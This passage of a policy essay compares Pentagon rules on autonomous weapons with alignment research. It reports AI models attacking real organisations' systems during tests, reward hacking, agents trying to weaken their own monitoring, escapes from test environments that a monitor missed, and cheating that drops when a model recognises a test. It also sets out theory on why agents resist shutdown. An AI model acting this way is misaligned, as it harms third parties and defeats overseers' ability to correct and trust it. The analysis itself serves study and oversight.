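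The Pentagon has published very little. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, conceded on 19 May that its inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile, Shalev reports. In July the Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released any findings, although the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. Central Command had received the results of an independent investigation in April. An official said the delay was because the failures went back years and involved several layers, according to the broadcaster KEYT. Members of Congress demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026). The findings were still secret on 26 November, according to O'Connor.

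The public evidence suggests that at least two groups had relevant duties. Intelligence staff had to keep the site's records up to date. According to The New York Times, Iran's navy had not historically been a top priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, which may help explain why they did not. The people who planned and approved the strike had to verify the target. Human Rights Watch argued in *Iran* (2026) that relying on outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. If CNN's sources are right about the warnings, that argument is very strong, because another check was plainly feasible.

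Nobody outside the government can tell whether the service has held anyone accountable. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports Baker's plausible argument that Maven and the officials behind it bore far more responsibility than Claude, because some people had failed to update a database and others had built a system "fast enough to make that failure lethal". Minab is an awkward case for Elish's theory, because the early speculation was about a chatbot, not a junior operator. But that speculation similarly drew attention away from the people who maintained the records and set the pace.

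Criminal responsibility is more disputed. Le Poidevin (2026), in *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, reported that on 17 September a UN fact-finding mission said it had reasonable grounds to believe that the United States was behind the strike and that it was a war crime. The mission identified the crime as launching an indiscriminate attack. According to Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, an article on an anti-war news site, the mission also rejected the explanation that a missile meant for the neighbouring base had hit the school by accident, and concluded that the United States had targeted the school building intentionally. Those who targeted it may still not have known it was a school, because people can aim precisely at a building they have misidentified.

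The mission's investigators said that American forces had acted recklessly, according to Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026). Whether the strikes were war crimes depends largely on whether recklessness is enough. The Yugoslavia tribunal accepted that it could be for attacks on civilians, but under the Pentagon's reasoning after Kunduz, no unintentional mistake would be a war crime. The mission also used a "reasonable grounds" standard, which is lower than a criminal court's, and it cannot try anyone.

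Its finding bears more directly on the fourth question, because if the attack was unlawful, the United States owes Iran reparation even if investigators never identify a guilty individual. Shalev reports that the mission wrote to Washington three times and received no reply.

Minab is poor evidence for a responsibility gap of the kind Matthias described. No machine behaved unforeseeably, and people could have caught the error at several stages. Responsibility is hard to assign because many people each contributed a small part and the government has kept the details secret. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that what matters most is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards".

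### "Ultimate human responsibility" in the Senate bill

According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill would require systems that let commanders and operators "exercise ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". It would also codify the Pentagon's review process and its standard of human judgment. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer credit the responsibility wording to an amendment by Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat. The Arms Control Association traces most of the text to the bill by Senators Coons and Reed, and substantial parts to one that Kelly wrote with Representative Suhas Subramanyam.

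Kelly's amendment refers to exercising responsibility, but people usually speak of exercising judgment and bearing responsibility, so it is unclear what the phrase adds. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer believe that the amendment would stop the Pentagon from removing people from the sequence of steps leading to a strike. Its wording does not clearly do that, since a commander could bear ultimate responsibility for drones that chose their own targets. The Arms Control Association observes that the committee largely endorsed the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons.

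The list of required features is more concrete. Systems would have to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or end an attack, have fail-safes for manual control, give operators enough data to monitor them, and record the data and logic behind their choice of targets. The drones in the tank example could not meet the first two requirements once their link had failed. They could still comply if the law required these features only in the design, but if it required them throughout an attack, it would prohibit drones that keep searching without a link, which the present directive allows if senior officials approve them.

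The record of target selection would help most in assigning responsibility afterwards, because investigators could see whether the drone had mistaken the lorry for a tank or someone had put lorries on its target list. The draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could help commanders spot a pattern before anyone was killed. But it would rely on the Pentagon's office of operational testing to check that systems work, and this year's budget request proposed a two-thirds cut to that office.

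The committee sent the bill to the full Senate in June by 18 votes to 9. Kelly voted against it despite his amendment, citing the bill's $1.15 trillion cost and the administration's conduct over the war with Iran. By 15 October the full House had passed its own version, which Cooper and Burke (2026) were still comparing with the Senate committee's draft in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. On 3 December Congress was still debating what to put in the bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026). The two chambers must agree on a single text before sending it to the president, so the provisions on human responsibility could still change or disappear.

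## Comparing autonomy and intent with alignment research

Whether anyone is at fault for a wrong attack depends largely on what people intended and how much they left to the machine. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue what people want, also write about autonomy and intent, but they use the words differently. The difference matters to an officer who buys a model from an AI company, because the company reports its test results in the researchers' terms, while the approval forms use the Pentagon's.

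### Autonomy as a function and as a length of task

Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon's autonomy depends on who selects the targets, not on how difficult its task is or how long it works alone. AI researchers more often ask how much of a job a system can finish before a person has to step in.

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, measures this with a "time horizon". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in human expert time, at which a model should succeed with a given probability, usually 50%. The measure comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), whose researchers timed experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI models. They then fitted a curve, which can be written as:

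*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)ᵇ)

Here *p* is the model's chance of completing a task that takes an expert time *t*, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The researchers estimated *h* at about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, a leading model of 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the best public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

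A model with a 27-hour horizon can replace 27 hours of human labour half the time, but models usually finish much faster than people, so the figure does not mean that the model works alone for 27 hours (METR, 2026). Nor does it mean that anyone can safely delegate 27-hour tasks. If *b* is 1, an invented value, the same model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 7 hours, and 98% of the time only on tasks of about 33 minutes. The 33-minute figure is only an illustration, because METR cautions that nobody can measure horizons at 99% reliability without much larger sets of tasks.

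Time horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work. METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, and estimated one model's horizon for physically making coffee at about two minutes. A long horizon in programming is therefore poor evidence that a model can recognise a tank under camouflage netting. Even within software, a tenfold increase in the horizon does not always represent the same gain in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

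*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) instead grades autonomy by the user's role. At level 1 the user is an operator who directs the work, and at level 2 a collaborator who shares it. At level 3 the user is a consultant whom the agent asks for advice, and at level 4 an approver who deals only with obstacles and risky steps. At level 5 the user is an observer with an emergency stop. The paper treats the level as a designer's choice, separate from the system's ability, so a very capable model can run at level 1. This makes the scale closer to military doctrine than a time horizon is.

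The table applies the three measures to four systems. The task lengths are rough estimates, except for the coding agent's.

| System | Under Directive 3000.09 | Role left to the user | Length of task in human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy drone hunting for radars | Autonomous | Observer at most | Seconds for each signal, repeated for up to nine hours |
| Tank drones still searching after the link fails | Autonomous | None, since nobody can stop them | Minutes |
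| Coding agent that writes a program alone | Not covered | Approver or observer | Up to 27 hours |
| Headquarters planner whose strikes an officer approves | Probably not covered | Approver | Possibly days |

The Harpy is autonomous by the Pentagon's definition, even though its task is simple. The directive does not cover the coding agent, which can do work that would take an expert more than a day.

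An assessor who uses only one measure is most likely to misjudge the planner. Over several hours, the planner might choose which video feeds to search, which sightings to discard and which tanks to put at the top of the list. The officer then selects the targets, which meets the directive's condition, but dozens of earlier choices have shaped what the officer sees. An assessor should therefore record both which targeting functions people have given up and how many choices the system makes between human decisions.

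### Whose intention counts

A Department of Defense directive requires weapons to complete engagements within limits "consistent with commander and operator intentions". The directive does not cover cases where the commander and the operator want different things. For example, the commander may intend to attack one formation, while the operator sets the weapon to attack every tank of a certain type. Alignment researchers face a similar problem when an AI model's developer and its user disagree.

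American officers also use "commander's intent" to mean a short statement of an operation's purpose, much like the higher-level intent in the 2017 British definition. A lieutenant told to "stop the tanks reaching the bridge" has the training and common sense not to shell the refugees on it, even if the order doesn't mention them, but engineers can't assume that a drone has either.

Even if everyone agrees on what the drone should do, alignment researchers ask whether training will produce a drone that does it. They distinguish two ways it may not.

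Designers may specify the wrong goal. They train many systems by giving a numerical reward for good behaviour, and the reward often only approximates what they want. Reward hacking means earning a high reward by exploiting the difference between the reward and the intended goal. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described a well-known case in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016). They trained a program to play a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course, assuming that a high score would mean a good race. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, but the program scored 20% more on average than human players.

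A system can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, if some other goal would have earned the same reward in training. In new conditions, the system keeps its skills but uses them for the wrong purpose, which is called goal misgeneralisation. Langosco and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program on a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the program still got past the obstacles skilfully but often ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

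Either could happen with the tank drones. Suppose a simulator counts a hit whenever a drone explodes next to a hot, tank-shaped object. The drones might learn to dive on burning wrecks, which are easy to find and never move. That would be reward hacking, and engineers could correct it by changing the scoring.

Now suppose the scoring is right, but a tank leads the convoy in every simulated battle. The drones might learn to attack whichever vehicle is in front. They would do perfectly on a test range laid out the same way, but would hit the first lorry in an aid convoy. Checking the scoring would not reveal the problem, so the engineers would have to vary the convoys.

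### Whether "failure" covers a wrong goal

The directive defines a failure as a loss of intended functionality or an "inability of the system to perform as intended or designed". Its open-ended list of possible causes includes human error, malfunctions, coding mistakes, jamming, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". Most of these are breakdowns, human mistakes or enemy interference, and the list does not include a system that competently pursues the wrong goal.

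The definition still covers the drone that attacks the leading lorry, because nobody intended it to do that. The clause on unanticipated situations would also apply if the engineers had never thought of a lorry at the front. But this clause places the cause on the battlefield. A lorry leading a convoy is not unusual, so the surprise is what the drone learned. If investigators recorded an "unanticipated situation", they might warn units about aid convoys but leave the drone's goal unchanged, and it could hit a bus next time.

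The drone that dives on wrecks is a harder case. An inability to perform "as intended or designed" could mean that the system performs neither as intended nor as designed, just as someone who is unable to read or write can do neither. A manufacturer could then argue that its drone did what the scoring rewarded and so performed as designed. The argument is weak, because the faulty scoring was a human error, which is on the list of causes, and because the Pentagon interprets its own directive. Adding the missing cause to the list would remove the doubt.

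A more serious limitation is that, under the directive, minimising failures means only reducing unintended engagements. Suppose training rewarded the drones for reporting tanks destroyed, and they learned to report misses as hits. A false report uses no force, so it is not an unintended engagement, but a commander who believed it might send infantry towards tanks that still worked. The Pentagon's principle that people must be able to deactivate systems showing "unintended behavior" is broader and would cover the false reports.

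### Claude models that attacked real systems

In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests. In each test, a model had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

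- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.
- An internal research model lost contact with its target, which had shut down automatically. It broke into a neighbouring system and stopped when it recognised a real company's name.
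- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, downloaded its users' data and deleted an account.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but the command did not work. After that it broke into a third party's machine.

Directive 3000.09 would not apply to any of the four cases, because it excludes cyber capabilities and does not bind companies. Its terms can still be tested on them.

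The directive does not define "misuse", which normally means deliberately using a system for a forbidden purpose. Nobody did that here. "Failure" fits better, because human error left the connection open. In July, Anthropic similarly described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures. On that reading, an investigator could have stopped after closing the connection and filing the report. In September, Anthropic withdrew that reading and concluded that the models' own behaviour had been misaligned, meaning that it departed from what their developers and users intended.

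"Unintended behavior" fits best among the Pentagon's terms. If the models had been weapons, Opus 4.7's attack would have been an unintended engagement, much like a strike on the second tank company. The target resembled the intended one and was within reach, but nobody had chosen it.

Calling a model's behavior "unintended" does not explain why the model did the wrong thing. To find out, Anthropic went back to particular points in the records, changed the model's input and sampled what it would do next.

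| Model | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Added a registration record for a business several years old | Acted against the real company's system in 67% of samples, against 69% without the change |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23%, almost all of it only reading |
| Opus 4.7 | Added an operator's note prohibiting access | 0% |
| Mythos 5, before it committed to the PyPI plan | Made the evidence of a real system stronger | Remarked that the target might be real in 88% of samples instead of about 11%, but acted outside its permitted area in about 45% either way |
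| Mythos 5 | Stated outright that the host was on the public internet | Never continued by the original route; looked for a simulated one in 22% |

Opus 4.7 behaved somewhat like a soldier who has misunderstood an order. It knew that the company was real, wrongly assumed that it had permission, and mostly stopped when told otherwise. Mythos 5 is more worrying because stronger evidence changed what it wrote but hardly changed what it did. When separate copies of the model were shown the same outputs one at a time, they judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system, but during the incident Mythos 5 had clearly treated only about 1% that way. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, and calls the model's willingness to continue despite possible harm reckless.

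The directive would classify both problems as "failure", but an official deciding whether to approve such a system would need to know which one it had. Clearer orders might be enough to fix the first, while the second probably calls for retraining.

It is less clear whether Mythos 5 had been given a wrong goal or had learned one. Anthropic found no single cause, but it suspects that reward hacking explains most of the difference in how often its models try to leave a restricted test environment. As evidence, it cites a version of Opus 4.8 that it had trained to reward hack. In a simulation, that version attacked a copy of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in 38% of runs, while none of the ordinary models did.

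Mythos 5 also shows signs of something like goal misgeneralisation, though Anthropic does not use that term. Anthropic thinks its models may lean towards believing they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure, because many training tasks use simulated websites. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless, dishonest or destructive acts on the ground that nothing was real. It was right about being in a simulation each time, so the habit did no damage until the model reached the real internet. Anthropic considers the excuse a bad one even in a simulation.

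Neither explanation accounts for everything. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had a goal beyond the assigned task. The models pursued that task past limits their users had in mind but had not written down, since none of the instructions listed the systems they were allowed to attack.

The directive's rules handle this better than its vocabulary does, because they require a weapon to break off or ask an operator whatever caused the problem. Two of the four models had lost their targets and would have stopped at that point under such a rule. When Anthropic replayed the internal model's run with a command that let it give up without penalty, the model used the command every time within four turns of losing its target.

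However, a language model may become less likely to follow a written limit as a task goes on. When Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the named systems were in scope just as Mythos 5 was about to take a harmful step, the model stopped 90% of the time. When the reminder came three turns earlier, it stopped only 40% of the time. If a language model were flying the tank drones, it might be much less likely to obey an order to stay inside the box an hour after launch. This is another reason, besides easier retesting, to write the boundary in conventional code.

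### The four terms in NSPM-11

The closest official American wording to the language of alignment is in NSPM-11. The White House requires the AI that national security agencies adopt to be "designed to be reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and tells agencies to give priority to research on these four properties. The word "alignment" does not appear in the memorandum. A system could have each property and still pursue the wrong goal:

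| Term | Definition, in brief | How a system could meet it with a wrong goal |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Performs as required, without failure, under given conditions | A drone that attacks leading vehicles never errs on a range where a tank always leads |
| Robustness | Maintains a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside its intended conditions | The same drone finds and hits leading vehicles just as well in snow |
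| Steerability | People can shape its internal behaviour to pursue given objectives | A model pursues a badly written objective exactly |
| Controllability | People can monitor its operation and outcomes and correct it as needed | Operators correct the errors they notice, but the planner's bad choices look normal |

Robustness could even make a wrong goal more dangerous. The program that ran past the coin had robust skills, and a less skilled one would have failed at the first obstacle. The definition also seems to conflict with the directive's rule on breaking off, because a robust system maintains its performance outside its intended conditions. Officials could reconcile the two by counting a correct decision to break off as good performance.

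Steerability is the only one of the four that concerns what a system pursues. The White House doesn't explain "internal behavior," an unusual phrase in a presidential document. It could mean that correct outputs are not enough, because a system can pass a test for the wrong reasons, or it could refer only to training and instructions. AI companies often use "steerable" for a model that readily follows instructions about its tone or role, so a supplier and an agency could both call a model steerable but mean different things.

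The definition also refers to an ability to shape a system, and people can have that ability but use it badly. Anthropic left some alignment training out of the final version of Mythos 5, partly because employees found that version much more usable, and now considers this a mistake. In a later experiment, a version of the model given more of this training averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. Mythos 5 was therefore steerable in the memorandum's sense when it attacked real systems.

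Controllability depends on people noticing a problem in time. It also does not clearly require the system to accept their correction, a disposition that researchers call corrigibility.

NSPM-11 also defines "AI incident response" to cover detecting and recovering from "performance degradation or data loss or spillage", including malfunctions and attacks by adversaries. Mythos 5's performance had not degraded when it published working malware, so an agency could conclude that a similar attack by its own model was not an AI incident, unless officials counted a victim's lost data. The public text defines the term but never uses it, so any effect would come through the classified annex or later guidance.

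The Pentagon could use the revision of Directive 3000.09 that the White House ordered to address wrong goals, by adding "pursuit of an objective that commanders or operators did not intend" to the directive's causes of failure. Testers would then have a reason to do with tanks what Langosco and colleagues did with the coin. They could put the tank at the back of the convoy and a lorry at the front, and see which one the drone attacks.

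## Comparing shutdown, oversight and testing with alignment research

Testers may discover that a drone has learned the wrong goal by putting a lorry at the front of a test convoy. If they miss the problem, someone has to stop the drone in the field, and the Pentagon requires equipment that makes this possible. Alignment researchers also ask whether a capable system would have a reason to prevent people from stopping it.

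### Deactivation and corrigibility

The last of the five AI principles in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 calls for "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". This ability is a feature of the equipment. For the tank drones, it could consist of an abort command, a radio to receive it and software to carry it out. An engineer can check each part. A strict reading of the principle would rule out any fire-and-forget missile that uses AI, so the Pentagon presumably also accepts built-in limits, such as a timer.

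Corrigibility concerns a system's goals. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an AI system corrigible if it "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention", even though rational agents have incentives to resist by default.

Those incentives do not require any fear of death. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Suppose the drones' software picks whichever action is predicted to destroy the most tanks. An aborted drone destroys none, so preventing an abort improves the result by this measure. If flying behind a ridge blocks the radio, the software may come to select routes behind ridges. The abort command would then work every time on an open test range but never reach the drone in battle.

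A drone sent to destroy tanks may need correcting even if that goal was exactly right at launch. If the two sides agree to a ceasefire ten minutes later, the commander no longer wants the tanks destroyed, but the drone still has the goal of destroying them.

Soares and colleagues looked for a utility function, a numerical score for outcomes, that would make an agent shut down safely when someone presses a button. The score must not reward the agent for preventing the press or for causing it. Suppose a completed mission scores 10. If shutdown scores 0, the agent gains by blocking the button. If shutdown scores 12, it gains by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by flying erratically until the operator gives up. If both score 10, the agent is indifferent, so it has no reason to keep its radio working to receive the shutdown command. None of the proposals Soares and colleagues examined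 met all their requirements, and they left the problem "wide-open".

Later papers list the requirements in slightly different ways. The table applies the main ones to the tank drones.

| Requirement | Example | Nearest provision in Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down when told to | The drone breaks off on command | Ability to disengage or deactivate |
| Do not prevent the command | It does not choose routes that block the radio | None |
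| Do not provoke the command | It does not fly erratically to get an abort | None |
| Pass the behaviour on | If it hands its target to another drone, that drone also obeys an abort | None |
| Do not deceive people | It does not report a miss as a hit | Transparent feedback on system status |
| Repair broken safety measures | It restores a failed abort receiver | None for the weapon itself; people must test safety features after software changes |

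The Pentagon's tests for unanticipated behaviour could reveal that a drone hides behind ridges, but only if the test terrain has ridges and the testers send abort commands during the trial.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the requirement not to provoke a shutdown, because an agent about to cause a catastrophe perhaps should encourage people to stop it. The paper also makes the right response to a shutdown command depend on the circumstances. A drone told to shut down above a village would do better to turn away and land in a field than to cut its motor and fall on the village. The Pentagon's directive uses two verbs, "disengage" and "deactivate", that could express this distinction, but it does not define either of them.

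*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function meets all the corrigibility criteria of Soares and colleagues in every situation the paper considers. In these situations, an agent that maximises a single running total of reward can either shut down, which earns zero from then on, or tamper with its reward so that it permanently receives more than twice the normal maximum. The proof does not rule out a safe drone, because a particular drone may have no means of changing its own reward. But engineers cannot rely on finding one reward function that makes every possible agent corrigible.

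*Human Control* (2023) analyses a way to remove an agent's incentive to interfere with a person's instructions. The designers score the agent on two cases, one where the instruction is "continue" and one where it is "stop", and treat the instruction in each case as set by something the agent cannot influence. They penalise the agent for carrying on after "stop". Since influencing the instruction cannot raise the score, the agent has no reason to try. The proof assumes that the person is vigilant enough to say "stop" when needed, and vigilance is also the weak point of military supervision.

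### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a game between a robot and a human to study when a machine would have reason to let a person stop it. The robot can switch itself off, act at once and disable its off switch, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but is unsure what that is.

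Suppose a tank drone has found a vehicle. The vehicle is an enemy tank with probability 0.6 and a farmer's tractor with probability 0.4. Attacking a tank is worth +10 and attacking a tractor is worth −20. These numbers are invented. The operator makes the wrong choice with probability *e* for either kind of vehicle, and the radio link fails with probability *q*.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
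|---|---|---|
| Attack without asking | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 | −2 |
| Break off | None needed | 0 |
| Ask a person who always judges correctly | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | 6 |
| Ask a person who errs with probability *e* | 0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 20 × *e* | 6 − 14*e* |
| The same, but break off if the link fails | (1 − *q*) × (6 − 14*e*) + *q* × 0 | (1 − *q*)(6 − 14*e*) |

Asking the operator is best when the operator judges perfectly, because they allow the good attacks and stop the bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that a robot never does worse by asking a human who chooses rationally. The robot gains nothing from asking if it is already certain of the answer, but it does strictly better whenever it thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

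Human error weakens the incentive to ask. Asking beats breaking off only if 6 − 14*e* is above zero, so the operator's error rate, *e*, must be below about 0.43. If the operator decides by coin toss, *e* is 0.5 and asking is worth −1. An unreliable link does not change the threshold, because it multiplies the value of asking by a positive number. If the operator errs 10% of the time and the link fails half the time, asking is still worth 2.3.

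The incentive can disappear long before the operator becomes that unreliable. If better software raises the drone's confidence that the vehicle is a tank to 0.9, attacking at once is worth 7. Asking is worth 9 − 11*e*, so it is better only while the operator errs less than about 18% of the time. Even with a perfect operator, asking is worth 9(1 − *q*), which falls below 7 once the link fails more than about 22% of the time. Heavy jamming would therefore give a drone with 0.9 confidence a reason to attack without asking. Ignoring people is sometimes the right choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone should not offer the child an off switch.

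The result also depends on the robot being roughly right about what the human wants. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows how a simple programming mistake, such as a wrong sign, can remove the incentive to defer. If the drone's software valued hitting a tractor at +20 instead of −20, it would calculate a value of 14 for attacking at once. If it also expected the operator to refuse attacks on tractors, it would calculate a value of only 6 for asking first. The paper argues persuasively that a shutdown button should not depend on the rest of the system working, because people need it most when everything else has failed.

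The game also assumes a well-informed operator. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) states that the human knows how much the action is worth and the robot does not. An operator with ten seconds and the drone's own video may have little more information than the drone does.

### The rule to break off or ask

The Pentagon directive's rule that a weapon must break off or ask an operator allows two of the three choices in the game, but not the third, acting without permission. The robot in the game asks because it is uncertain about what people want, whereas the directive's rule depends on limits such as time and area.

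A drone must stop or ask when it reaches the limit of its permitted area or time, even if it is 99% sure of its target. Within those limits, a drone that is only 60% sure it has found a tank may attack, unless its designers have set a higher confidence threshold. The directive deals with uncertain identification through its requirements on testing and on risks to non-targets.

Fixed limits have a large advantage over the incentive in the game because they do not depend on the drone's estimates. A drone with a wrong sign in its software would still stop at the boundary if the boundary were in separate code. But it will sometimes give up a good attack. If the link is down and there is a 90% chance that the vehicle is a tank, breaking off at the limit gives up an expected value of 7. The Pentagon accepts giving up some good attacks but not all of them, since its directive is not meant to achieve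 the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets".

A time limit can also lead software that learns by trial and error to attack doubtful targets. If training rewards hits and the drone must break off after 15 minutes, the software might learn to attack such targets in the last minute, because it will have no later chance, while still obeying the time limit. Designers could prevent this by also requiring the drone to ask an operator when its confidence is low, and to break off if nobody answers.

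### Whether weapons have goals

A weapons engineer could reply that most of this is irrelevant, because most weapons today have no goals in the relevant sense. The Harpy, for example, does not estimate what would happen if someone switched it off, and could not act on such an estimate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite a similar argument about AI in general, that a machine will not resist being switched off unless someone programs it to protect itself.

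A system can resist shutdown only if it can take actions that affect whether people can stop it, and something makes it favour those actions. The Harpy and most other weapons in service do not meet these conditions, so the Pentagon's attention to switches, communication links and timers is appropriate for them.

The general argument is weaker, because self-protection can arise without anyone programming it. The drone that flies behind ridges could learn to do this in a simulator because routes with poor reception led to fewer aborts and more hits. It would not need to understand what an abort is. The drone's ability to receive the command matters more than whether an engineer calls this behavior a goal.

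According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site iFeng, OpenAI reported that its agents had tried to alter their own records and weaken the monitoring of its internal work. The agents openly described these attempts in their written reasoning. They were language models, not weapons, but an armed force could use similar models in the headquarters planner that ranks tanks and assigns drones. An assessor should therefore ask whether the planner is corrigible, even when the drones are too simple for the question to apply.

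### Supervising work that people cannot check

An officer with a working off switch for the planner may still not know when to use it. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for the problem of supervising AI whose work is too long, too fast or too difficult for the supervisor to check.

The American standard of human judgment assumes that trained people can evaluate what a system proposes if it presents the information well. This is reasonable for a single picture of a tank. But if an AI planner has watched 40 video feeds for six hours and recommends attacking at a bridge, an officer would need 240 hours to watch the same footage. The officer can check the final picture of the tanks, but not whether the planner was right to discard a sighting of refugees on the same road.

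This differs from automation bias, because paying more attention would not help. An officer who cannot tell a good plan from a bad one will be wrong about half the time (an *e* of about 0.5 in the off-switch game), and asking that officer is worse than calling off the attack. If the officer approved the attack, the records would still show that a person had approved it.

To help the supervisor, researchers have proposed dividing the work into pieces small enough for people to check, having a second AI criticise the first one's work, or having two AIs argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. For example, a second model might show the officer the ten discarded sightings that most contradict the bridge plan. If this reduced *e* from 0.5 to 0.2, the value of asking would rise from −1 to 3.2. But if both models had learned to overlook refugees, *e* would stay the same and the officer would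 feel more confident.

Military rules do not require any of these methods. An assessor could test them by planting errors in plans and comparing how many bad plans officers catch with and without the second model.

*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), divides oversight into auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. The Pentagon's rough equivalents are tests and senior reviews before deployment, operators during use, and inquiries after incidents. Each becomes less reliable if a model's records no longer show how it reached a decision.

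### Reading a model's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning as they work, in a text called a chain of thought. Developers often have a second AI read this text, along with a record of the model's actions, and block anything suspicious (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025) called this monitoring a promising way to detect an intention to misbehave, but warned that it was imperfect and might not last.

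Seventeen months later, it is already getting weaker. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, tested leading models for AISI before their release and found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than they had expected. iFeng gives the main results:

- OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing down any steps that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models, the limit was about 6 minutes.
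- Recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.
- Some models could get out of a weakly protected test environment without alerting a monitor that saw only their actions. Claude Mythos 5.2 managed this in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15% for earlier models.

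The last figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so the model succeeded in about 16% of all runs. Researchers had told it to attempt the escape and were using a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor also caught nearly all the attempts that required the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning.

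For a military planner, the mathematics result is probably the most important of the three. An analyst may need less than 40 minutes to choose which of two sightings to believe. A model that can do work of that difficulty without writing it down could leave the decisive step out of its log, even with no intention to hide it. The comparison is loose because skill at competition mathematics may not carry over to assessing a battlefield. Still, an investigator should not assume that tidy reasoning in a planner's log is complete.

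### Models that recognise tests

The UK researchers also found that some models behave differently when they are monitored. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to iFeng. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

A model can suspect that it is being tested without changing its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test, from evaluation invariance, how similarly it behaves whether or not it is being tested. Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 during its own audits and judged that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But as cheema complains, the company's report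 contains little or nothing on how much the model's behaviour changed, or whether it became better or worse.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude models a task designed to tempt them into cheating. In some runs, the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. peralice describes the work as tentative; it took a couple of days and used one artificial task for this comparison. If the result holds more widely, testers who told Fable 5.2 it was being tested would underestimate how often it cheats by a factor of nearly five.

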